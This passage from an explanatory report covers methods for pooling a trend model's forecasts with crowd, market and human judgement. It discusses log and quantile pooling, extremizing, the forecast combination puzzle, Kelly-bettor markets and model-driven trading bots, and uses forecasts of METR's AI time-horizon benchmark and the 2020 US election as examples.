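METR's horizon grows by doubling, so a forecast of half the true value is about as wrong as a forecast of twice the true value. Averaging logarithms treats these two mistakes alike. With weight w on the model, the pooled median is

6.4^w × 3.4^(1 − w) hours

With equal weights, this gives √(6.4 × 3.4), or about 4.7 hours, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary average. The choice matters more when the forecasts are far apart. For forecasts of 2 and 32 hours, an ordinary average gives 17 hours, while pooling in log units gives 8 hours.

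A weight of 0.29, from the table's row for a correlation of 0.5, would lower the pooled median to 4.1 hours. Choosing a different crowd changes the pooled median less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 hours among the general public. Pooling these equally with the model gives medians of 4.7 and 4.4 hours.

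Answering a yes/no question about passing four hours requires each forecast's whole distribution, not only its median. Suppose both forecasts have the spread of 0.89 doublings worked out earlier for the model. This is an assumption for the crowd, since its spread can't be worked out from its median. The model then gives a 78% chance of passing four hours and the crowd gives 40%. Their linear pool gives 59%.

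The other common method is to average *quantiles*. The forecaster averages the two 10th percentiles, then the two 20th percentiles and so on, again in log units. This gives 60%, practically the same answer.

The two methods differ more in the tails. Quantile averaging keeps the spread at 0.89 doublings and gives a 2.3% chance of more than 16 hours. The linear pool's spread also includes the disagreement between the medians, which raises the spread to 1.0 doublings and the chance to 3.7%. Krüger shows that if the components' stated uncertainty is correct on average, both methods are too cautious under the usual score for distributions, though quantile averaging is less so.

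On a single question, a pooled numerical forecast can be closer to the outcome than both of its components, which is impossible for a pooled probability of a yes/no event. The 4.7-hour forecast would be closer than both if the final record fell between about 4.0 and 5.5 hours. The second-hand figures from November imply a record nearer eight hours, which is above both components, so the model alone would be closer than any average of the two. The crowd's median had also been out of date since METR's measurement of 8 May, because it then allowed for almost no further growth.

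### Linear pools, log-odds pools and extremizing

An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A *log-odds pool* averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds. For Wisconsin, the model's odds were 32.3 and the market's were 2.125. Their geometric mean is 8.29, which is a probability of 89%.

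*Extremizing* pushes a pooled probability towards 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which multiplies the log odds by a. Any a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme, and any a below 1 pulls it back towards 50%. Here are the three methods applied to Wisconsin, with a set to 1.5 for illustration:

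| Method | Chance of a Biden win | Score if he wins | Score if he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.681 |
| Log-odds pool | 89.2% | 0.012 | 0.796 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized | 96.0% | 0.002 | 0.921 |

Biden won, so the boldest method scored best on this one question.

A log-odds pool gives more influence to whichever component is more certain. If the model had given 99.9% instead of 97%, the linear pool would have risen by 1.5 points and the log-odds pool by almost 9, to 98%. A component at 100% forces the log-odds pool to 100%, whatever the other component's probability. This is a serious drawback for scaling models. In the four-hour example, parameter error alone implied a 99.9% chance, and a log-odds pool would have stayed close to that number. The modeller needs to include the other sources of error before pooling.

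Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing. The first is that probabilities are bounded. If the right answer is 90%, random error can raise a forecast by at most 10 points but lower it by as much as 90, so the mean tends to be too close to 50%. The median mostly avoids this problem.

Their other reason for extremizing is that each person lacks some relevant information and so makes a less extreme forecast. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each receives a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would reach odds of 49/9, or 84%. A linear pool and a log-odds pool both give 70%, while extremizing with a = 2 gives the same 84%. If the two had seen the *same* evidence, 70% would be right and a should be 1.

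Krüger derives a similar result from the Brier identity. If both components score on average what their probabilities imply, their linear pool is underconfident. With equal weights and D at 0.04, the pool's score will on average be 0.02 better than its probabilities imply.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts to estimate how much to extremize. According to a summary in *Aggregating forecasts*, the method scored better than the mean, the median and several more elaborate pools, with *a* between about 1.2 and 3.9. Those values come from combining many people, each with some private information, so they do not transfer directly to a hybrid of one model and one crowd median, especially if the crowd has studied the model's data. In the two-forecaster example, *a* can only range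 from 1 (complete overlap) to 2 (no overlap). Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the argument to numbers by pushing a weighted average of forecasts away from the value people would expect before seeing any specific evidence. For a stable quantity, a long-run average can supply that value, but it is hard to say what the value should be for a time horizon that doubles every few months.

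### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A weight estimated from past results often does worse than a simple average, even though the best weight is rarely exactly one half. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. Wang and colleagues cite the M4 competition, a large public contest in forecasting numerical series, where an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series and a median of four simple models came sixth for single-number forecasts.

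Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by the noise in the estimated weights. The Bates and Granger formula is optimal if the variances and the correlation are known, but a forecaster has to estimate them. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, it adds an extra term to the variance of the combined error:

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

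For probabilities, the matching penalty is D times the variance of the estimated weight. Equal weights have no variance, but their penalty is D times the squared distance between the best weight and one half. So equal weights do better, on average, whenever the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than that distance.

The number of past questions needed to beat equal weights can be surprisingly high. The best weight is the slope of a regression line through the origin, with m − c as the input and y − c as the output. Its standard error over n independent questions is therefore roughly

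√(pooled score / (nD))

In the earlier table, the crowd scores 0.15 and D is 0.04. If the model scores 0.17, its best weight is 0.25, and a forecaster needs about 59 resolved questions to estimate a weight that does better than one half. If the model scores 0.16, its best weight is 0.375, and the forecaster needs about 231. The closer the model and the crowd are in accuracy, the more data a forecaster needs to improve on a simple average, and the smaller the possible improvement.

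*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists structural breaks, or changes in the process that generates the data, among the other reasons a simple average can beat estimated weights. A weight fitted before a break may be wrong after it. For example, a trend model that did well while the doubling time was steady would carry too much weight just after the pace changed. Weak forecasts are another cause, because if no component predicts much, the best weights are close to equal anyway. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Smith and Wallis also found that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are nearly equal. They advise anyone who estimates weights to use only each forecast's past accuracy and ignore the correlation between errors, since estimating that correlation adds more noise.

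*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variation in the underlying forecasts can easily hide even large differences due to the weights, so the usual tests cannot distinguish estimated weights from simpler ones. A study in which estimated weights fail to beat equal weights may just have had too little power to detect an improvement.

Equal weighting also makes assumptions. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average needs no information about accuracy or dependence, but treats the forecasts as *exchangeable*, as if swapping their labels would make no difference. This assumption is reasonable for two similar election models, but less so for a fitted curve and a crowd of several hundred people. For two components, Krüger's condition is weaker than exchangeability. Equal weights are best if both components have the same expected score, even if they differ in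 other ways.

Equal weights also depend on what the forecaster counts as one forecast. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, combined forecasts of US COVID-19 cases and deaths from 46 computational models with forecasts from people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform. They treated each person as one more model, so in their equal-weight version the total weight of human judgement depended on how many people took part. A single scaling model added to 200 forecasters in this way would get a weight of about 0.5%. To give the model half the weight, the forecaster has to combine the crowd's forecasts first and then average the result with the model's forecast.

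### Where a weight can come from

The forecaster can leave the weight at one half or estimate it from past scores with the formulas above. McAndrew and colleagues compared the two approaches by finding the weights that would have scored best on earlier surveys and applying them to the next one. They had only twelve forecasting targets and concluded that it was still unclear which approach was better.

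They also had to deal with missing forecasts. By the modellers' deadline, the average person had failed to submit 71% of the forecasts, compared with 34% for the average computational model. They had to either drop most of the people or fill in the missing forecasts with a statistical rule, and the results depended on the rule. A platform median avoids much of this problem because it exists for every question that anyone answers, though the people contributing to it change from one question to the next.

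A weight can also vary with the time left until a question resolves. Lee and colleagues had their ten language models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with web search but without seeing the price. Just after the markets opened, four of the ten models scored better than the price. A quarter of the way through, one did, and from halfway onwards none did. They suggest that early prices reflect few trades and so miss some public information. On this evidence, a language model should get less weight relative to the market price as the deadline approaches.

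Sethi and colleagues found the opposite in the 2020 election, where the market was more accurate months ahead and the polling model did better from September onwards. Polls become more informative as an election approaches, which could explain the difference. A rule for changing the weight over time therefore has to come from evidence on the same kind of model and question. A trend model of AI progress resembles the election model in that each new measurement shortens the distance it has to extrapolate.

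The type of question can matter as much as the timing. Seven of the ten language models beat the market price when it was between 40% and 60%, and none did when it was above 90% or below 10%. Part of this contrast arises because Lee and colleagues measure skill as a percentage of the market's Brier score. A correct price of 95% has an expected score of only 0.0475, so a forecast of 85%, which adds 0.01, looks 21% worse. At a correct price of 50%, the same 10-point error looks only 4% worse. They give no confidence intervals for these subgroups. Still, a sensible rule might give a model more weight on questions priced near 50% than on those priced near 0% or 100%.

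AI questions may be more usefully divided into quantities with a long measured trend, such as Epoch's index, and events with no trend to extrapolate, such as whether a company will delay a release. A scaling model should get substantial weight on the quantities and little or none on the events. But splitting the questions this way leaves fewer past results from which to estimate each weight.

A formula can also use the disagreement, m − c, because it is known before the question resolves. Krüger suggests predicting each component's score from the size of the disagreement and its stated uncertainty, then setting the weight separately for each question. This also needs a long record, since the forecaster has to learn which component tends to be right when they are far apart.

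The remaining option is to set the weight by judgement. A forecaster might set the model's weight at 0.3 because the trend rests on only a few recent points, or at 0.7 because few people have answered the question. This is less risky than it sounds, because the score changes little near the best weight. With D at 0.04, choosing 0.3 when 0.5 was best, or 0.5 when 0.3 was best, makes the score worse by 0.0016. The bigger danger is that the forecaster moves the weight close to 0 or 1 on every question, and so uses one forecast and nearly ignores the other. Fixing the weight in advance for a whole batch of questions prevents that, and it lets other people check afterwards whether the judgement was good.

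## Combining by trade: the case for letting the market set the weight

Suppose a trend model gives a 78% chance that METR's best 80% time horizon will pass four hours by the end of the year, while a contract that pays $1 if it does sells for 60 cents. Traders who trust the model expect to make 18 cents per contract, so they buy, and traders who know why the model's estimate is too high sell to them. The resulting price already reflects how far people who lose money if they are wrong trust the model. On this view, pooling the price with the model afterwards is unnecessary and would count the model twice.

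Supporters of this position add that the market corrects its own weights. Traders who follow a bad model lose money and have less to bet with next time, so the model's influence shrinks without anyone estimating a weight.

Some evidence fits the claim that prices already contain the information in simple models. *Prediction Without Markets* compared the Las Vegas betting market for professional football with a three-parameter statistical model and found that the market was only 3% more accurate at predicting final scores. We would expect a small advantage like this if bettors knew everything in the model and a little more, but it also means that their extra judgement improved accuracy by only 3%.

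### The price as a wealth-weighted average

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market in which every trader follows the *Kelly rule*, staking the fraction of her money that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she believes the event has probability p and the contract costs q, with p above q, that fraction is (p − q) / (1 − q). If p is below q, she stakes (q − p) / q of her money on contracts against the event, which cost 1 − q.

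Buying and selling then balance at

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is one trader's share of all the money in the market. This is a linear pool with wealth as the weights. When the question resolves, a trader's share changes to

- w × p / q if the event happened
- w × (1 − p) / (1 − q) if it did not

These formulas are also Bayes' rule. If w is the prior probability that a trader's beliefs are the correct ones, the trader's new share is the posterior probability after seeing the outcome.

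As an example, let a bot trade on a model's forecasts against everyone else, treated as one trader, with $1,000 on each side. On the first question the bot's belief is 80% and the others' is 50%, so the price is 65 cents. The bot stakes 0.15 / 0.35, or 43% of its money, and gets 659 contracts for $429. The others pay $231 for the opposite side of those contracts. The event happens, and the bot ends up with $1,231 of the $2,000. Two more questions follow:

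| Question | Bot's belief | Others' belief | Bot's share before | Price | Event happened? | Bot's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 65¢ | Yes | 62% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 62% | 58¢ | Yes | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 82¢ | No | 41% |

The bot was closer to the outcome on two of the three questions and had a slightly better Brier score than the others, 0.313 against 0.323, but it still lost influence overall. Wealth depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes a confident miss more heavily than the Brier score does. On the third question, the bot had given the actual outcome 10% and the others had given it 40%, so the bot's wealth relative to theirs fell by a factor of four.

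This matters especially for scaling models whose intervals are too narrow. In the four-hour example from April, counting only parameter error gave a 99.9% chance that the horizon would reach four hours, while counting all the errors gave 77%. A Kelly bot that believed the 99.9% figure and faced a price of 77 cents would stake 99.6% of its money. If the horizon then stayed below four hours, the model would have almost no weight on any later question.

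Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the market can do than any one trader. The loss, for the market or a trader, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes. The market's loss can exceed a trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. This limit is 0.69 for a trader who starts with half the money and 4.6 for one who starts with 1%, however many questions there are and whatever their outcomes. So over a long series of questions the market does nearly as well per question as its best trader, even though nobody knew at the start who that would be.

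### The best trader and the best mixture

The guarantee compares the market with its best single trader, but the best weight in a linear pool produces a mixture that can be better than both components.

Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, show that the weights a market sets can be far from the weights that would give an accurate forecast. In their simulation, two traders bet 100,000 times on an event that happens 60% of the time. One always puts the probability at 30% and the other at 80%. When both make full Kelly bets, the second trader ends up with all the money and the price settles at 80%. An average with a weight of 0.4 on the first trader and 0.6 on the second would have been exactly 60%.

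If each trader instead stakes only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive and the average price is 60%. Kets and colleagues conclude that a market's price can match the true probability only if some relatively inaccurate traders survive. The set-up is artificial, since real traders change their minds and AI questions are not repeats of one event, but the result is still a problem for the claim that money should simply flow to whoever is right. If a model and a crowd make different mistakes and traders bet heavily on each, one of the two forecasts will eventually stop influencing the price.

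Cautious betting has a natural interpretation. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)q

A modeller who trusts the model only halfway can therefore set λ to 0.5. The model's weight in the price is then proportional to λ times its wealth. In a simulation of 100 traders with λ at 0.2, the price tracked a running frequency in which each outcome counted 4% less each period, so its influence halved after about 17 periods. This makes the price fluctuate needlessly when the underlying odds are stable, but it might help in forecasting AI progress, where a trend can break and old successes stop being informative.

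The weighted-average result also depends on how traders treat risk. It holds approximately for most risk-averse traders, but not for those who care only about expected profit and bet everything they have. Suppose a bot with 30% of the money puts the probability of an event at 80%, and everyone else puts it at 50%. If all the traders are Kelly bettors, the price is 59 cents. If they all ignore risk, the price is 50 cents and the bot's forecast has no effect on it, because at any higher price the others would want to sell more than the bot could buy.

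### A bot that trades on a model's forecasts

Sethi and colleagues propose putting the model into the market deliberately instead of hoping that traders have read it. Their bot takes its beliefs from the model and starts with a budget. Its attitude to risk comes from a utility function of final wealth,

u(w) = w^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where a higher ρ makes it more cautious and ρ = 1 stands for log(w), the Kelly case. With cash y and z contracts on a yes/no event, facing a price q, it buys the number x that maximises

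p × u(y − qx + z + x) + (1 − p) × u(y − qx)

A negative x means selling. A solvency limit also rules out any trade that could leave the bot owing money.

The bot can post its own offers to buy and sell instead of waiting for a price, so people always have someone to trade with. Sethi and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, to which the model assigns probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The bot starts with $1,000, log utility and no contracts. The table shows its offers before and after one trade.

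| Outcome | Belief | Buys, before | Sells, before | Buys, after | Sells, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48 at 29¢ | 46 at 31¢ | 51 at 28¢ | 47 at 30¢ |
| 2 | 50% | 40 at 49¢ | 40 at 51¢ | 28 at 50¢ | 11 at 51¢ |
| 3 | 20% | 64 at 19¢ | 60 at 21¢ | 17 at 20¢ | 42 at 21¢ |

The quantities come from the Kelly rule. At 29 cents, for example, the bot's quantity is 1,000 × 0.01 / (0.29 × 0.71), which rounds down to 48 contracts.

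A person who doubts outcome 1 sells the bot all 48 contracts at 29 cents. The bot now has $986.08 in cash and 48 contracts that pay only if outcome 1 occurs. It cancels its other offers and calculates new ones. It will now sell outcome 1 at 30 cents, which matches its own probability estimate, because the sale reduces its risk even though it earns nothing on average. It will also pay a full 50 cents for outcome 2, since that contract pays off when the ones it holds don't.

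Betting against outcome 1 cost the person 71 cents per contract, or $34 in total, and moved the midpoint of the bot's two prices for outcome 1 from 30 to 29 cents. With log utility, the bot's orders grow in proportion to its wealth, so moving a $100,000 bot by a cent would take about $3,400. The bot's budget therefore sets the model's starting weight. Trade can adjust that weight later, but the organisers still have to choose where it starts, just as someone had to choose the weight of one half in the pooling formula.

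The bot differs from an ordinary market maker, which tries to earn the gap between buying and selling prices and updates its estimates from other people's trades. The bot's probability for outcome 1 stays at 30% no matter how many people bet against it, until the model changes or the bot runs short of money.

### The 2020 profit test

Sethi and colleagues tested how such a bot would have done using *The Economist*'s model in the 2020 US presidential election. They gave it log utility and a separate $1,000 budget for each of 13 contested states, so winnings in one state could not fund bets in another. The bot traded once a day at PredictIt's closing prices from 1 April to 2 November.

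In Wisconsin the bot first bet against Biden, because the market's probability of a Biden win was then higher than the model's. It reversed its position from late April onwards. By the eve of the election it held 1,484 Biden contracts and less than $90 in cash. Biden won, and the bot finished with $1,574. If he had lost, it would have lost over 90% of its money.

Across the 13 states the bot made $2,045, a return of 16%. It lost $660 in Florida and $393 in North Carolina, where the model had favoured Biden but Trump won.

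After seven months of trading, the portfolio was worth $13,038 on the eve of the election, $38 more than at the start, so almost all the profit came from the election results. The bot was betting on Biden in every state except Texas, so the 13 bets were close to one large bet that he would do better than market prices implied.

Sethi and colleagues recalculated the profit with different winners in the three closest states:

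| States that Biden loses instead | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | $2,045 |
| Georgia | $1,310 |
| Arizona | $1,297 |
| Wisconsin | $561 |
| Georgia and Wisconsin | −$174 |
| Arizona and Wisconsin | −$187 |
| All three | −$922 |

Biden's margins in Arizona and Wisconsin added up to 31,141 votes. If Trump had won both states, the model would have lost money with the same probabilities, and its influence on the next election's prices would have fallen instead of risen. Profit depends on a great deal of luck as well as accuracy, and we can't separate the two using one election.

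The 16% also leaves out trading costs. PredictIt took 10% of traders' profits, which would have come to $334 if charged only on the final gains in the nine profitable states. The whole test is hypothetical because PredictIt did not allow automated trading.

Even taken at face value, the profit would barely have changed the model's weight. A bot that started with 10% of the money in the market would have ended with about 11.6%, and probably less, because a bot that large would have moved prices against itself. By comparison, the simple average of model and market, which scored better than either alone over the period, gave the model 50% of the weight from the first day.

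### People and bots in one market

The profit test only matched a bot against past prices, so nobody could react to the bot. *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets* (Nagar and Malone, 2011) reports an experiment in which people and bots traded with each other. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions* (Nagar, 2012) gives the fullest account.

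The experiment had 351 participants in 20 sessions of 15 to 19 people. They watched video of an American football game that stopped just before a play, then had three and a half minutes to trade contracts on whether the team would run or pass. They could earn a bonus of up to 75% of their base pay, depending on their final balance. Ten bots, each a simple neural network, also traded in half of each session's 20 markets, and the participants did not know which half. The bots' only inputs were the down number, the distance to the next first down, the previous play and the market price. Another ten sessions had only bots, which gave ten prices per play for each kind of market.

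| Market | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Favoured the right play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.197 | 0.415 | 69.5% |
| Bots only | 0.172 | 0.349 | 71% |
| People and bots | 0.150 | 0.350 | 83% |

The mixed markets had the best squared error and tied with the bot-only markets on absolute error. Nagar attributes the gain to people and bots making different mistakes. People hedged too much, with half their prices between 40% and 60%. The bots' prices were more extreme but badly wrong on four of the 20 plays. For example, before two of the plays, the team lined up in a formation that football fans associate with passing. Markets with only people put the chance of a pass at 70% and 77% on average, while markets with only bots, which could not see the formation, put it at 31% and 14.5%.

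This is good evidence that mixing people and bots in one market can work, but weaker evidence that trade was the reason. Nagar writes that the combination was more accurate than either group whatever the mechanism, and he was not sure that a market would ever beat a simple average. By the Brier identity, an equal-weight average of the two separate prices would also have scored 0.150 if they typically differed by 37 points. They differed by more than that on both of the plays above.

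The experiment was also too short to test whether traders' gains and losses would produce the right weights. Participants' balances carried over from one market to the next, but the bots were present for only ten plays per session. All 600 prices refer to the same 20 plays from one game, so a few unusual plays could have changed the ranking. Later work has mostly avoided the cost of recruiting people. Chakravorti and Singh (2022), for instance, supplemented a market of bots with simulated agents that imitate simple human behaviour.

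### Profit measures trading as well as forecasting

The theory assumes that traders turn beliefs into bets perfectly and at no cost, but real bots do so imperfectly and at some cost. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, another exchange, where they could choose from all its markets, and lost 1.1% on average.

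If wealth set the weights, these models would have much less influence after the Kalshi results and about the same influence as before after the Polymarket results. The forecasters were the same on both exchanges, but the markets and the rules for choosing among them differed, and Zhang and colleagues cannot tell which difference explains the gap.

Within a single exchange, too, a higher win rate did not guarantee a better return. On Polymarket, xAI's Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85%, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A trader who buys favourites at 90 cents wins often but earns little each time, and one who buys long shots can lose nine times in ten and still break even.

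All six models are now several generations old, and newer ones may trade better. It is still hard to judge a model's skill from its profit, though a fixed betting rule like the one Sethi and colleagues use would make this easier. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) takes a similar approach by keeping the forecasts fixed and comparing only the rules that turn them into trades.

Trading costs are a smaller problem. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. The fee is a quarter of that for an offer that waits in the order book. Zhang and colleagues put the usual gap between buying and selling prices at 2 to 5 cents, and a trader loses about half of it on entry. For an immediate trade at 50 cents to be worth making, a bot's forecast must differ from the price by about 3 or 4 points. A 4-point error in the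 price adds only 0.0016 to its expected Brier score.

### Money tied up for years

On distant questions, tying up money costs a trader much more than fees do. Suppose a bot is 95% sure that a contract will pay one dollar when it resolves in four years, and its money could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in four years is worth 82 cents today, so the bot should pay at most 78 cents for the contract. Selling also ties up money, so the bot should not sell below 96 cents. It has no reason to trade at prices between 78 and 96 cents. With three months to go, that range narrows to 94–95 cents.

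The range extends much further below 95% than above it, so long waits pull high prices down towards 50% and, by symmetry, push low prices up. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry, but when the event was far off, they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones.

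Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which removes part of this bias. Traders can also sell before a contract resolves if they can find a buyer. The bias is small for a question about METR's chart this December but large for one about human-level AI in 2035.

### Thin markets

Brown and Yang, in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, used a natural experiment to study how the number of participants affects prices. Every other year, the tennis championships at Queen's Club in London overlap with a major football tournament, and betting on the tennis falls. Tennis prices were significantly less informative in those years. In laboratory experiments with few traders and complex information, Healy and colleagues (2010) found that a poll repeated over several rounds beat the market. Most markets on AI benchmarks look more like these cases than like a market on a presidential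 election.

A bot could help by always offering to trade, and Sethi and colleagues expect the smaller gaps between buying and selling prices to attract more people. But the bot's money can also outweigh theirs. If the bot has 90% of the money and puts the probability at 80%, while everyone else puts it at 50%, the price is 77 cents. An observer would take that for the market's forecast, although it is nearly all the model's.

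A smaller budget avoids this but makes the bot easy to exploit. Suppose a laboratory announces a record score at noon and the modeller doesn't enter it until the next morning. Until then, anyone can buy from the bot at the old price. The resulting loss reduces the model's future influence, even though it reflects how often the modeller updates the data rather than how good the trend line is. The bot should probably withdraw its offers whenever news is due.

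### How slowly wealth learns

The largest limitation for AI questions is that few of them resolve. Suppose every question has a true chance of 70%, the model always gives 70% and the other traders always give 60%. A bot that starts with 10% of the money and places full Kelly bets on the model's forecasts needs about 100 resolved questions before its expected progress brings it to half. Luck still matters a lot at that point, since one standard deviation either way covers shares from about 12% to 88%. If the other traders give 50% instead, the bot needs only about 27 questions, but a crowd that has seen METR's chart is unlikely to be that far off.

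This is much the same problem that makes estimated weights worse than equal ones in small samples, and using a market to estimate the weights doesn't add data about AI forecasts. The market's one extra source of data is the money traders can bring from betting on other subjects, but success at betting on sport or elections may be weak evidence of how well someone understands AI benchmarks.

New money can also arrive faster than bad traders lose theirs. The theory assumes a fixed pool of wealth that only changes hands. In the 2020 state markets, daily volume on the eve of the election was a thousand times what it had been in April. On 8 November, the day after news organisations called the election for Biden, prices still implied only an 86% chance that he had won Arizona and a 93% chance that he had won Nevada. Sethi and colleagues attribute this partly to traders convinced that the results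 would be overturned.

PredictIt's cap of $850 per contract slowed the process further. The cap stops one rich trader from distorting a price, but it also means that a trader who has been right for years can have no more influence than a newcomer with $850. Rules that protect a market from manipulation can therefore prevent it from giving more weight to accurate traders.

### Platforms without trading

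A modeller can enter a model's probabilities on Metaculus, but they are only one of possibly hundreds of entries in the median, and a good record does not give them more weight.

Anyone can still apply the wealth formulas on paper. An analyst gives the model and the platform's median an imaginary $1,000 each, uses their shares of the total as weights, and updates the shares after each question resolves. The guarantee about the best trader also holds here, because it depends only on the arithmetic. There are no fees, no money is tied up, and nobody can exploit a stale forecast.

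This version is an outside formula, and it lacks the main attraction of a real market, where people with new information have a reason to bet against the model before the question resolves. It also tends to put nearly all the weight on one component eventually, as in the simulation by Kets and colleagues. Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount slows this. With λ at 0.2 for both sides, the model's share over the three questions in the first table would have risen from 50% to 55% after the two successes and fallen to 49% after the miss, instead of rising to 74% and falling to 41%.

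## Showing the model to forecasters: the case for leaving the weighing to people

If METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measurements, a trend model fitted to the old tasks would still give the same forecast, and a formula with a fixed weight would rely on that forecast as much as before. A forecaster who knows about the change can give the model less weight on questions about METR's chart and the same weight as before on questions about Epoch's index.

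The main reason to show people the model's output and let them decide how far to follow it is that they may notice a failed assumption long before enough questions have resolved for a formula to adjust. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, people can use context missing from a model's dataset and tend to forecast better than quantitative methods when data are sparse. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its Hybrid Forecasting Competition with similar reasoning, expecting statistical forecasts to cover many questions cheaply but to do badly on new or unusual political events.

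Critics worry that people will *anchor* on the model, staying too close to its number even when they have good reason to move away. They also worry that people will change a good forecast for no good reason.

### What planners do to a statistical forecast

Much of the evidence on needless changes comes from companies that predict demand for their products. Software forecasts each product's sales, and a planner sees the forecast and may change it.

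For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. On average, planners changed 75% of them. They changed 91% at a food manufacturer but about 8% at a retailer, where four people had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

With the retailer excluded, the changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the error would have fallen by over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones. They blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

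Large changes also helped more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take some nerve, so planners make them only when they have solid information about a coming event. Small changes were often tweaks, or responses to random movements in a sales graph. This supports a limited case for human weighing, that people improve on a model when they know a specific fact it lacks.

The retailer's planners seemed at first to have done badly, because their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is higher than likely sales, so the error measure was unfair to them. Forecasters of AI progress could have the same problem. Someone who thinks a question is about real work, when it resolves by METR's chart, will seem to have adjusted a trend model badly.

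Newer evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments helped, especially large ones. However, there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This seriously weakens the argument that people know when to depart from a model.

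The direction of the bias probably does not carry over to AI. The forecasters who expected laboratories to hold back high Cybench scores in 2025 had a specific reason to forecast below the trend, but that reason was wrong.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's competition tested human weighing on a much wider range of questions. A team based mainly at the University of Southern California built one of the competing systems, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports how SAGE did in the competition's second trial, from April to November 2019.

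The trial had 398 questions on subjects such as politics, disease and financial markets. They had two to five possible answers each and stayed open for 87 days on average. An earlier question on the platform, described in *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019), was whether Japan's Nikkei 225 index would close above 21,750 on 11 January 2019, below 20,550 or somewhere in between. Like this one, about 45% of the trial's questions concerned a quantity with a clear historical series.

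The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy. The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 participants to three arms:

- **Data (190 people).** They saw charts of past values and related news articles.
- **Data and model (158 people).** They also saw a model's prediction on the chart.
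- **Adjustable model (199 people).** They could also switch to another model, choose which years of data it used, or set the mean and variance of the forecast themselves.

The control group was 538 people from the same pool who saw neither charts nor predictions. A separate evaluation team ran this group on a different platform.

The adjustable arm tested a possible remedy for *algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's (2015) name for people's habit of choosing human forecasters over better algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

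The prediction on the chart came from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its past values and errors. It was available for only 177 of the 398 questions, so even people in the model arms answered most questions without it. The rules also prohibited tuning a model by hand, and new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before a question opened. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to carefully developed models in more stable settings.

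### How SAGE set the weights

In SAGE, each person decided how much weight to give the model, and an algorithm then made a weighted combination of everyone's forecasts and the models' own.

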